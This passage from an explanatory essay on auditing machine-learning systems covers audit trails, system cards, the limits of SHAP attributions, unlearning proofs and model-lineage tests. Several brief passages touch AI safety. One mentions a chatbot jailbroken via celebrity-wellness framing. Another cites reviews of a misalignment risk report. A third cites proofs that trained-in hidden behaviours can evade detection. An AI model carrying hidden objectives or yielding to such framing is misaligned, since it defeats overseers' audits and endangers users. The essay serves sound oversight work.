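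The auditor needs the unfavourable test results because a few good ones can mislead. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a fairness test on any one sample of applicants, and the engineers test it on 20 separate samples. The chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the lender hands over only a report of a passed test, the auditor will see a genuine pass and draw the wrong conclusion. A complete list of tests would show the failures, and later entries would show what the engineers did about them.

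Approvals and reasons are easy to lose even when nobody wants to hide them. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible don't think to record organisational decisions. The manager who set the cutoff at 0.45 may have explained it in a meeting where nobody took minutes. Two years later, the auditor could interview the manager, but would have only the manager's memory to rely on.

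Changes after launch are a bigger problem for systems built on language models, because staff can alter a system's behaviour without retraining the model. They can rewrite the standing instructions, connect the system to a different database or adjust a filter. An auditor who knows only the name of the model would miss these changes.

### Traceability and explainability

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) distinguishes traceability from explainability. Explainability concerns whether and how people can interpret a model's decisions, while traceability concerns whether they can reconstruct how a pipeline used its data. A system can have one without the other. Anyone can follow a three-line rule list, even if nobody knows who wrote it. Engineers can keep an excellent log of how they trained a neural network that none of them can explain.

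"Traceability" means something more ambitious in some work on language models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, uses it to mean the ability to link a model's output to the source data. This is much harder than keeping a log of versions, because a trained model's weights don't link back to its training data by default. A provider that advertises a traceable system should therefore specify what it can trace.

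#### Audit trails

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe the most complete of these records in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. An audit trail is a dated sequence of technical events and human decisions, with safeguards that make later alterations detectable. Each entry records what happened, who or what did it, and which model, dataset or deployment was involved. People add entries when they approve something, waive a normal control or vouch for a fact, and they must give their reasons and any conditions.

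The lender's audit trail might include these entries:

| Date | Event | Responsible | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Dataset registered | Data team | 46,100 applications kept, 3,900 removed because the applicant had moved house within the year |
| 17 March | Model trained | Engineers | Version 3, with code and settings attached |
| 24 March | Launch approved | Credit manager | Cutoff of 0.45, with reasons |
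| 26 March | Version 3 launched | Operations team | All online applications |
| 2 April | Bias test completed | Risk team | Refusal rates by sex and age |

The auditor can see that the risk team finished the bias test nine days after the manager approved the launch. The test report alone might look fine. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk systems could require an approval to appear in the audit trail before any deployment. A similar rule could require the bias test to come before the approval.

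Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for audit trails with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators must find out which version the customer used, what instructions it had been given, who approved it and whether anyone had made emergency changes. Many organisations today would have to search emails, configuration files and several tracking tools for these facts, but with an audit trail the investigators could establish them in a few queries. They would still have to interview staff to learn why the chatbot gave bad advice, because a trail shows the order of events, not their causes.

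#### System cards

A system card is a document, usually public, that describes an AI system to the people who might use it. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), divides the usual contents into four categories: intended use, details of the model and data, performance, and known limitations and biases. OpenAI and Anthropic publish cards for their main models.

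Published cards usually omit much of what an auditor needs. Sidhpurwala and colleagues find that the cards contain little or nothing about where the training data came from or how developers cleaned it, so readers can't check the developer's claims. Most focus on the model and leave out surrounding components such as databases and access controls. Few include a running record of failures and fixes.

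Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a card with a list of hazards and a history of changes. In their example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developers give the hazard a number, strengthen a safety filter, change the chatbot's instructions and publish a new version of the card that lists the hazard and both changes. An auditor could then test whether those changes work. The card would still be a summary written by the developer, so the auditor would want the underlying records too.

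#### Records of individual training examples

A card or an audit trail may identify the training file without showing how the training process used each application in it. Chen, Liu and Fayek's system, FG-Trac, keeps five kinds of log at this level:

- a coded identifier for each person in the data;
- whether the developers used each example for training, validation or testing;
- for models that combine several types of data, such as scans and text, which type received most attention;
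- an estimate of how each training example affected particular predictions;
- the times, model versions and computing costs of the main training events.

The second log would settle the lender's problem with leaked test cases, provided that duplicate applications had the same identifier. The fourth log requires a calculation. FG-Trac saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. It then estimates the influence of training example *j* on another case *i* as

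I(j → i) = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, j)

The sum runs over the checkpoints c, and θ_c is the model's parameters at each one. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about a case, and its gradient ∇ℓ shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If the total is positive, learning from example *j* tended to improve the model's prediction for case *i*, and if it is negative, to worsen it.

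Suppose the lender's model has two parameters and two checkpoints, and the auditor wants to know how one old loan influenced the prediction for another borrower. At the first checkpoint, the gradients are (0.2, −0.1) for the borrower and (0.3, 0.1) for the loan, so their dot product is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. At the second, they are (0.1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.2), so the dot product is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The total is 0.02, which means the old loan slightly helped the prediction.

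FG-Trac is also a kind of attribution, but it assigns credit to training examples instead of input features. It can't assign any credit to the 3,900 applications that staff removed before training. Chen, Liu and Fayek tested FG-Trac on an image-recognition network and a medical system that combined several types of data, and reported that it did not reduce predictive performance.

### Cost, volume and secrecy

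Companies object that keeping all these records would cost too much, but the cost depends heavily on the type of record. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library that engineers can attach to common training software with a few lines of code, though they present it as a demonstration, not a full product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest generating system cards automatically whenever developers build a new version. Automation works well for recording versions and settings, but the manager would still have to write down the reason for choosing 0.45.

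Influence estimates require far more computation. With 10 checkpoints, 50,000 training loans and 100 borrowers to investigate, FG-Trac would have to make 50 million comparisons, each involving every parameter in the model. That is manageable for a small credit model but much harder for a language model, which can have a trillion parameters and learn from trillions of words. The auditor of a large model could reasonably settle for records of datasets and versions, and request influence estimates only for a few disputed cases.

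Too many records can also make an audit harder. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a company can hide a problem in a mass of documents, deliberately or by accident, and that recording everything threatens people's privacy. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to whoever reviews them. These criteria are sensible, but they leave the company to judge in advance what a future auditor will consider relevant, and an incomplete record can point the auditor to the wrong cause. The lender would be safest if it agreed with its regulator or auditor on which records to keep before development begins.

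Trade secrets are probably the most common objection. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the EU in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Kroll and colleagues also doubt the value of source code on its own, which supports Google's point about code. But Google's claim was about verifying performance, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who asks where the data came from.

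Casper and colleagues propose three ways to protect secrets while giving auditors more access:

- **Restricted interfaces.** Auditors run their analyses on the company's computers without copying the model. In one version, they develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs the tests on the real ones.
- **On-site review.** Auditors work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.
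- **Confidentiality duties.** Contracts and professional rules make auditors liable for leaks, as they already do in financial auditing.

On-site review would also protect the lender's past applicants, because their personal data would not leave the building. The security of restricted interfaces is less certain. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could reconstruct a model from some combinations of outputs, and that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible remains an open problem. They suggest a procedure for companies to challenge particular requests. They also note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors.

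A supplier can share records with another company without revealing their full contents. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a version number and a few non-sensitive facts. The lender's auditor could then confirm that the supplier had recorded, say, a test of version 2.1, but would still need to see the test to judge its quality.

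Security is a more serious objection when a record describes how to defeat a system's safeguards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend publishing the design, the test methods and a general account of the hazards, but sharing exact attack methods only through trusted channels. They cite open-source software, where public scrutiny helped people find and fix flaws faster. An auditor bound by confidentiality could be one such channel, so the security objection is stronger against publication than against an audit.

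### What developers disclose now

Outsiders can see very little of this evidence for the largest systems. Hohensinner and colleagues report that major developers of language models keep their training processes and the origins of their data secret, largely for commercial reasons. Smaller developers also often disclose little. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had more than 1.7 million of them by mid-2025, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation. Meta has published 22 system cards on how Facebook and Instagram rank content and on similar systems, but advertising systems across the industry are less evenly documented.

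Some outside reviewers see more than the public does, on terms that vary by review. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has public and internal versions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluation group METR, used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

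Jurkovic and colleagues still had narrow access. They based their review only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers could not know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review to be published.

The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave the reviewers the private report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any important finding depended on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning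 threshold. The lender's auditor could ask for the same terms, which would let the lender protect its trade secrets and its applicants' data but not hide that it had redacted the report.

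## Do feature attributions describe the model correctly?

Development records don't show how a model turned one applicant's debt into a low score. Supporters of attribution think SHAP can show this, and critics doubt it. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "correct" can mean several things. When an auditor reads that debt contributed −0.16, the software may have miscalculated the number. The number may be accurate but measure something other than what the auditor wanted to know. Or another competent analyst may have reported a different number for the same model and applicant.

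### Errors in the calculation

Miscalculation is the simplest of these problems. A model with forty features has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders in which to add them, so general-purpose SHAP software tries only a sample. If one feature's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 100 random orders will typically be off by about 0.005, and the average over 10,000 orders by about 0.0005. An error of 0.005 hardly matters for a score of −0.16, but if the top two features score −0.021 and −0.019, it could lead a lender to give an applicant the wrong main reason for a refusal.

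TreeSHAP computes exact values for tree models, so it avoids this error. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a July 2026 article in the AI assurance newsletter The Burden of Proof, says that it is provably hard to guarantee the accuracy of estimates for models in general. It adds that TreeSHAP still has trouble with correlated features. A very small model shows why more exact computation can't solve that problem.

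### One model, two sets of scores

A model takes two features, outputs the first and ignores the second. The two features are always equal in the lender's data. Both are 1 for this applicant and average 0 across all applicants. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same model with features that average one half.

When only the second feature is known, SHAP software has to fill in a value for the first. It can draw the first feature independently, from any applicant, which gives an average output of 0. Or it can draw only from applicants whose second feature is also 1, and since their first feature is 1 too, the output is 1.

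| Features known | Output with independent drawing | Output with matched drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent drawing, the first feature adds 1 in either order and the second adds nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0. With matched drawing, whichever feature comes first in the order adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each feature scores 0.5.

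Two exact calculations on the same model therefore give different answers about whether it uses the second feature. If that feature were marital status, matched drawing could lead an auditor to accuse the lender of using a field that the model ignores.

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent drawing because a program's inputs cause its output, and anyone can change one input while leaving the others alone. They think a score should reflect the effect of that change. The original SHAP paper defined its scores by matched drawing but used independent drawing as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong, and worry that other researchers will try to improve SHAP by matching more precisely. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, find that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model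 give very different results. They conclude that the value's uniqueness is meaningless as a reason to trust any one of these methods.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better choice depends on what somebody wants to know. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP score, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by the scores from independent drawing. This was almost bound to happen for a linear model like theirs, because the independent score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output falls when the average replaces the feature.

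Matched drawing did better when the goal was to learn about the world. In simulated data on drug response, it found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response. It can also help auditors check whether a model tracks a field it doesn't receive. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model of death rates without body mass index, and matched drawing still gave body mass index a substantial score because the model used features correlated with it. A score like this would help an auditor looking for proxies for ethnicity, but it would mislead one checking whether the model receives ethnicity as an input.

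The two kinds of score can also diverge when features are correlated but not identical. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes a model that adds two correlated features, each with an average of 0. If the correlation is 0.8 and an applicant has 2 for the first feature and 0 for the second, independent drawing gives scores of 2 and 0, while matched drawing gives 2.8 and −0.8. The second feature adds nothing to the sum, but matched drawing gives it a negative score because its value is below the roughly 1.6 expected from the first feature alone.

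Independent drawing, however, creates applicants who could not exist. In the two-feature example, it can pair a 1 with a −1, although the features are always equal. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how this forces a model to extrapolate into regions where it had little or no training data. Suppose a second model outputs the second feature and ignores the first. It gives every real applicant the same result as the original model, but independent drawing reverses the scores, to 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The reversal reflects a real difference in the two models' code, but that difference affects nobody unless the two features stop being equal in future.

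### Accurate scores that mislead

An analyst also has to choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the most important feature, and even the sign of a score, can change depending on whether the analyst explains a probability, its log-odds or the final accept-or-reject decision. In the lender's case, suppose the background dataset contains one person and produces the same four values as before: 0.50, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.38. With a cutoff of 0.45, the first two are grants and the last two are refusals. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, debt scores −1, and income's small positive score falls to 0 because income never changes the decision.

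A feature can also get a nonzero score when it made no difference to the person's outcome. For example, a lender might grant a loan to anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home. If the four possible combinations are equally common in the background dataset, SHAP starts from 0.75, the share of people who get a loan. For an applicant with a guarantor but no home, it gives +0.375 to the guarantor and −0.125 to the missing home, even though the guarantor was enough to get the loan with or without a home.

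*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the outcome, as with the home above. The paper proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, some yes-or-no models give an irrelevant feature the largest score. These models were built for the proof, so they don't show how often this happens in lending. Because such models exist, though, an auditor can't treat an exact ranking as a list of what the decision depended on.

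Some criticism concerns how scores relate to the outside world. Suppose the income on a loan application includes a one-off bonus, which a separate field also records. The bonus has nothing to do with repayment, but a good model would subtract it from income to get a better predictor of repayment. Statisticians call such a field a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, published in April 2026, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors. This is a serious fault if a bank wants to learn who repays loans, but not if an auditor wants to know which fields the model uses, because the model does use the bonus.

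The same distinction affects a simulation that two Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino, ran to examine the assumption that features are independent. They described it in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the staff blog Bank Underground. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

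Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles a feature's values. They then compared each ranking with the true weights, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They repeated the process 500 times.

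With independent features, agreement on the top ten features was close to 1. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

These numbers are worrying for a bank that uses attribution to learn what drives defaults, since weak correlations are normal in credit data. They are weaker evidence that attribution misdescribes models, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that had generated the data, not with what each model had learned. A random forest may really have split its reliance between two correlated features, and a method that reported this accurately would have scored badly. The scores therefore combine the model's errors with the explanation's. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting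 scores for groups of related features and testing how the output changes when the inputs change, which is useful whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), proves the best-known negative result. The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. SHAP is complete because its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output, and linear because its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, is also complete and linear.

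The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, meaning that models in the class can behave differently near the applicant and compensate for the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Even when a model has only one feature, the attribution may not show whether a small change in that feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose that a model uses only debt, its output for the applicant is 0.38, and its average output over the background dataset is 0.50. Completeness requires the attribution for debt to be −0.12. Slightly less debt could raise the applicant's output in one such model and lower it in another, with the outputs for other people keeping the average at 0.50. The attribution is −0.12 in both cases, so the auditor can't use it to determine which model the lender has. Linearity helps extend the argument to models with many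 features.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a test in which the auditor uses the scores to decide whether, for example, slightly less debt would help this applicant. The test has two success rates, which are how often the auditor says yes when the answer is yes and how often the auditor says no when it is no. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, and always saying yes gives 100% and 0%. The two rates add up to 100% in both cases, as they do for any other form of guessing. The theorem shows that, for any rule based on complete and linear scores, the worst-case total over the class of models is at most 100%, which is no better than guessing.

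The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on a particular lender's model, or how often it fails in practice. It also doesn't cover linear models, whose weights and averages determine the scores completely. It doesn't rule out using gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, or testing the model directly. An auditor who wants to know what effect £3,000 less debt would have can resubmit the application with that change.

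The theorem limits what someone can infer from one method's scores, and it would still hold if every analyst used the same software. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that disagreement among attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, which is a different claim.

### What a score lets an auditor exclude

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025) represent the auditor's prior knowledge as a set of models that the lender might have. Learning that the applicant scored 0.38 rules out every model that would have given a different score, and learning the SHAP values rules out some more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the SHAP values further narrow down how the model could treat some sample of other people.

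SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income. A deep enough tree can place any finite sample of other applicants in tiny regions that avoid those exact values, and then give them any scores without changing the first applicant's explanation.

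Limiting the tree's depth solves this, at least formally. A tree with at most K levels of questions can produce at most 2ᴷ different outputs, which is 8 for three levels and 1,024 for ten. Once the sample of other applicants is large enough, the tree has too few different outputs to match an arbitrary explanation, so the SHAP values rule out some possibilities.

The negative result assumes exact SHAP values and an honest provider, and it holds for any finite number of explanations. If an auditor has SHAP reports for 10,000 applicants but doesn't know how complex the tree is, they can't conclude anything with certainty about other applicants that the 10,000 scores didn't already support. Günther and colleagues also examine the case of two features that are always equal. In that case, SHAP with independent drawing can be uninformative even for simple models, because someone could get almost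 any explanation by altering the model's outputs for impossible applicants, without changing any real decision.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what the auditor can exclude with certainty. Probable conclusions are left to future research. Ordinary training software isn't designed to build trees whose output varies wildly from one applicant to the next, so an auditor may reasonably consider such a tree unlikely. Günther and colleagues also accept that explanations are useful for finding bugs. But an auditor who relies on SHAP should also get the depth of the trees from the lender, or a limit on how quickly the score can change, and check it against the model file.

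### Tests of the methods since 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested attribution methods by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and generating the explanations again. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of gradient saliency, stayed the same.

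In another test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using the model. Integrated Gradients had a less obvious problem. After several layers of the network were randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the map, although the correlation with the original scores had fallen to about zero.

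Later work weakened the test's conclusions about individual methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, randomises the last three layers of a network as a complementary check and acknowledges the test's shortcomings. An auditor can use the test to reject an explanation that ignores the model, but passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly.

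In 2022 Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" and compared six attribution methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This doesn't show whether some of the methods were right and others wrong.

Recent results suggest that tests of faithfulness often can't show whether an attribution describes the model correctly. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies neural networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the location that a gradient method ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, had almost identical results on average. But the three methods highlighted different families of features, so an auditor could have received a different account of the model from each method, supported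 by nearly the same test result.

Some results also support the defenders of attribution. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests a counterfactual attribution method on 30 series of sales data. Hiding the inputs in order of attributed importance damaged the forecast much faster than hiding them in random order, and revealing them in order of attributed importance restored it faster. Both differences were statistically significant in every repetition, so the scores clearly contain information about the forecasting model. But a ranking can beat a random order without being correct, and an auditor who has to name the main reason for a refusal needs the highest-ranked input to be the right one.

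Attributions can also differ between retrained versions of the same model. *Signal or noise?*, a March 2026 study of networks that classify heart recordings, trained models on the same data with different random starting points. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The maps may be noisy, or the models may rely on different parts of the recording, in which case each map could be accurate for its own model. The lender therefore shouldn't assume that an explanation of one version of its model applies to the next, even if the training data and accuracy are the same.

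#### Stability in fraud detection

*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026), which found a correlation of only 0.49 between two SHAP tools, also measured how stable SHAP rankings are. Uddin and Aziz drew 30 samples of 200 transactions each and ranked the features by SHAP importance in each sample. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

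| Model | SHAP tool | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | TreeExplainer | 0.9912 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | DeepExplainer | 0.4962 |
| Transformer | GradientExplainer | 0.5092 |
| Graph neural network | KernelExplainer | 1.0000 |

The graph network's perfect result is less impressive than it looks because SHAP ranked 64 internal quantities that the network had calculated, rather than the 431 original features. A compliance officer therefore couldn't read the ranking as a list of facts about a transaction.

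Uddin and Aziz conclude that SHAP is stable enough for regulatory documentation with XGBoost but should be used with caution with the LSTM. SHAP's stability differs greatly between the two models, which supports defenders who recommend exact calculation for tree models. The result doesn't show whether two analysts would agree about one transaction, because each sample contained different transactions. It also doesn't show that the stable ranking is correct, since a tool that always listed the features in alphabetical order would score a perfect 1 for stability.

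Uddin and Aziz's test of faithfulness separates the models much less clearly. It measures how well a model still detects fraud when it keeps only its top SHAP features. With five features, the LSTM scored 0.4949, which they describe as near chance, and XGBoost scored 0.5000.

### What careful use can fix

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these findings and reply that the findings concern careless use. An analyst can calculate the scores exactly, publish the settings, repeat the analysis and ask a narrower question. Sarpong and Commey, who hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The Burden of Proof recommends that organisations document the conditions under which an explanation is valid before they use it as evidence. Each of these remedies corrects only some errors.

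| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation for tree models | Error from sampling the orders | Correlated features and the choice of comparison |
| Stated background data, drawing rule and output | Unexplained differences between analysts | The stated choices may not suit the question |
| Repeated runs with several settings | Hidden noise and hidden sensitivity to the settings | Errors that every run shares |
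| A narrower question | Conclusions that the scores can't support | Other questions about the same model |

Stating the settings helps most with disagreements between analysts over scores. If two analysts use the same model file, background dataset, drawing rule and output, TreeSHAP should give them the same scores apart from rounding. Stating the settings also makes it easier to spot when a lender has chosen them for convenience, though it doesn't prevent the lender from doing so.

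Narrowing the question is probably the most valuable of the four. "Why did the model refuse this person?" has no single answer that a list of scores could give, but a narrower question such as "Does the vendor's forty-field model ever use marital status?" does. With independent drawing, a single TreeSHAP score clearly different from zero shows that the model uses marital status. Zeros are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might use marital status only for a kind of applicant that the auditor didn't include, or its effects might cancel out in the average.

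A direct test with paired applications works better than SHAP for a question that narrow. Attribution is more useful earlier, when the auditor has forty fields and doesn't know which to test. It is reliable enough to direct an auditor's attention in this way on a tree model with published settings. The evidence for its reliability is much weaker for neural networks and for audits that treat the ranking itself as the finding.

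If the calculation were exact, the background dataset suited the question and every analyst got the same result, the lender's −0.16 would accurately describe how the finished model treats this applicant's debt. It would not show whether the engineers had trained five versions and thrown away the one that treated men and women most equally, because the version they kept would give −0.16 either way.

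## Can a system's history be recovered from the finished model?

An auditor who wants to know about discarded versions can use methods other than SHAP. White-box access gives the auditor every weight in the model, and researchers have developed tests for signs of a model's origins in its weights and outputs. If these tests could reconstruct how the lender built its model, the lender's own records would matter much less. Some of these tests work well, but all of them are limited for a simple reason.

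### Different data, same model

Two lenders with the same model get the same SHAP scores for the same applicant and background dataset, even if one labelled its training data carefully and the other carelessly. Different histories can produce the same model. For example, a model that predicts the mean of its training data for everybody will predict 4 whether it was trained on 2, 4 and 6 or on 3, 4 and 5.

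The argument applies to any test that uses only the finished model, so a better tool would not help. An auditor who reads every weight in this model will find a single number, 4, in both cases.

A prediction of 4 rules out some histories, since training on 1, 2 and 3 would have given 2. But an auditor can't tell from it whether somebody removed data. If the first team deletes the 4 from its data and retrains on 2 and 6, the model still predicts 4.

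A neural network can have billions of weights, so two datasets are very unlikely to produce exactly the same ones by accident. But *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can produce the same model under the training method most neural networks use.

### Proving that data is gone

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of part of a model's training data, for example after a person withdraws permission to use their record. The developer can delete the record and retrain from scratch, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. Other methods need less computation because they adjust the existing weights, and their designers often judge success by how close the result is to a retrained model.

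Thudi and colleagues argue that this standard doesn't work, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. Neural networks usually learn in many small steps. At each step the software takes a small batch of examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce almost the same average change, much as 2, 4, 6 and 3, 4, 5 both average 4.

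Their theorem allows any margin of error above zero, however small. For almost any dataset, there is a larger dataset containing it that shares no examples with some other dataset, yet the same sequence of intermediate models is consistent with training on either. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Training averages over batches, as described above.
- All the examples come independently from the same source.
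- The model's owner can choose the batch size and collect as many further examples as needed.
- Each step has to match only within the margin of error, not exactly.

A lender has a limited number of past applicants, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular record in its files is replaceable. In practice, however, Thudi and colleagues got close matches on a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

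A developer therefore can't prove it removed a record by pointing to the weights, because the weights could be the same either way. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check that the developer used a suitable removal procedure and ran it correctly. If a former applicant asked the lender to remove their data from the model, the lender would need evidence of what its engineers did.

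Other researchers doubt that a developer could make a false claim undetected. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps to measure the small rounding differences that arise on ordinary hardware. Existing methods of substituting data left errors often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who reran the steps would notice. Suliman and colleagues also describe work by Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no error at all, which is feasible only if the auditor has the original hardware and software.

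Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show that suitable substitutes are rare. If ε is the margin of error, the volume of data points that could replace a given one shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in each data point, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression r is 2, so with 20 values per data point, reducing the margin tenfold reduces this bound a billionfold. A dishonest developer would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for.

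These replies reassure only an auditor who has the training record, including the intermediate models and the data the developer says it used at each step. None of the checks works on the finished model alone, although a developer can prepare proofs of its work during training.

Audits that search for trained-in objectives face a similar difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours are impossible to find even with full access to the model.

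### Signs of an earlier model

Comparing the weights of two different models can show whether they have a common ancestor. Developers often fine-tune an existing network, which means training it further on new data, and the fine-tuned model usually keeps much of the original's structure. A network trained from a different set of random starting weights does not share that structure.

Suppose a vendor sells the lender a language model for reading applicants' letters and says it trained the model from scratch. An auditor who obtains the weights can compare them with those of public models.

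Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, designed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. The units inside a network layer can be in any order without affecting the output, so if two models started from separate random weights, the tenth unit in one is no more likely to resemble the tenth unit in the other than the ninth or eleventh. One test shuffles the units of one model 99 times and measures how well each arrangement matches the other model. If the original order matches better than all 99 shuffled ones, the models are probably related, because that would happen only one time in 100 for independent models.

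Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 public models with the same design. These form 210 pairs, and the tests identified all 69 related pairs. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. They could still link another descendant of Llama 2 to its origin after its developers trained it on 750 billion more tokens (words or parts of words).

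A dishonest developer could defeat the shuffling test by rearranging the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that withstands this, though it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) compares models by multiplying together the weight matrices in each block of a network, subtracting a component that all trained networks of this type share, and measuring how similar the remainders are. It reports an AUROC of 1.0 on two benchmarks.

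AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for fraud models. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Suppose three related pairs score 0.99, 0.94 and 0.86, and two unrelated pairs score 0.003 and 0.002. The related pair scores higher in all six possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 1. If one unrelated pair scored 0.90 instead, the related pair would score higher in five of the six, for an AUROC of 0.83.

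The average scores on the benchmark of small language models were far apart:

| How the second model was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Storing the first model's weights less precisely | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning the first model | 0.980 |
| Deleting 30–70% of the first model's weights | 0.937 |
| Training from scratch, partly on the first model's outputs | 0.002 |
| Training independently | 0.003 |

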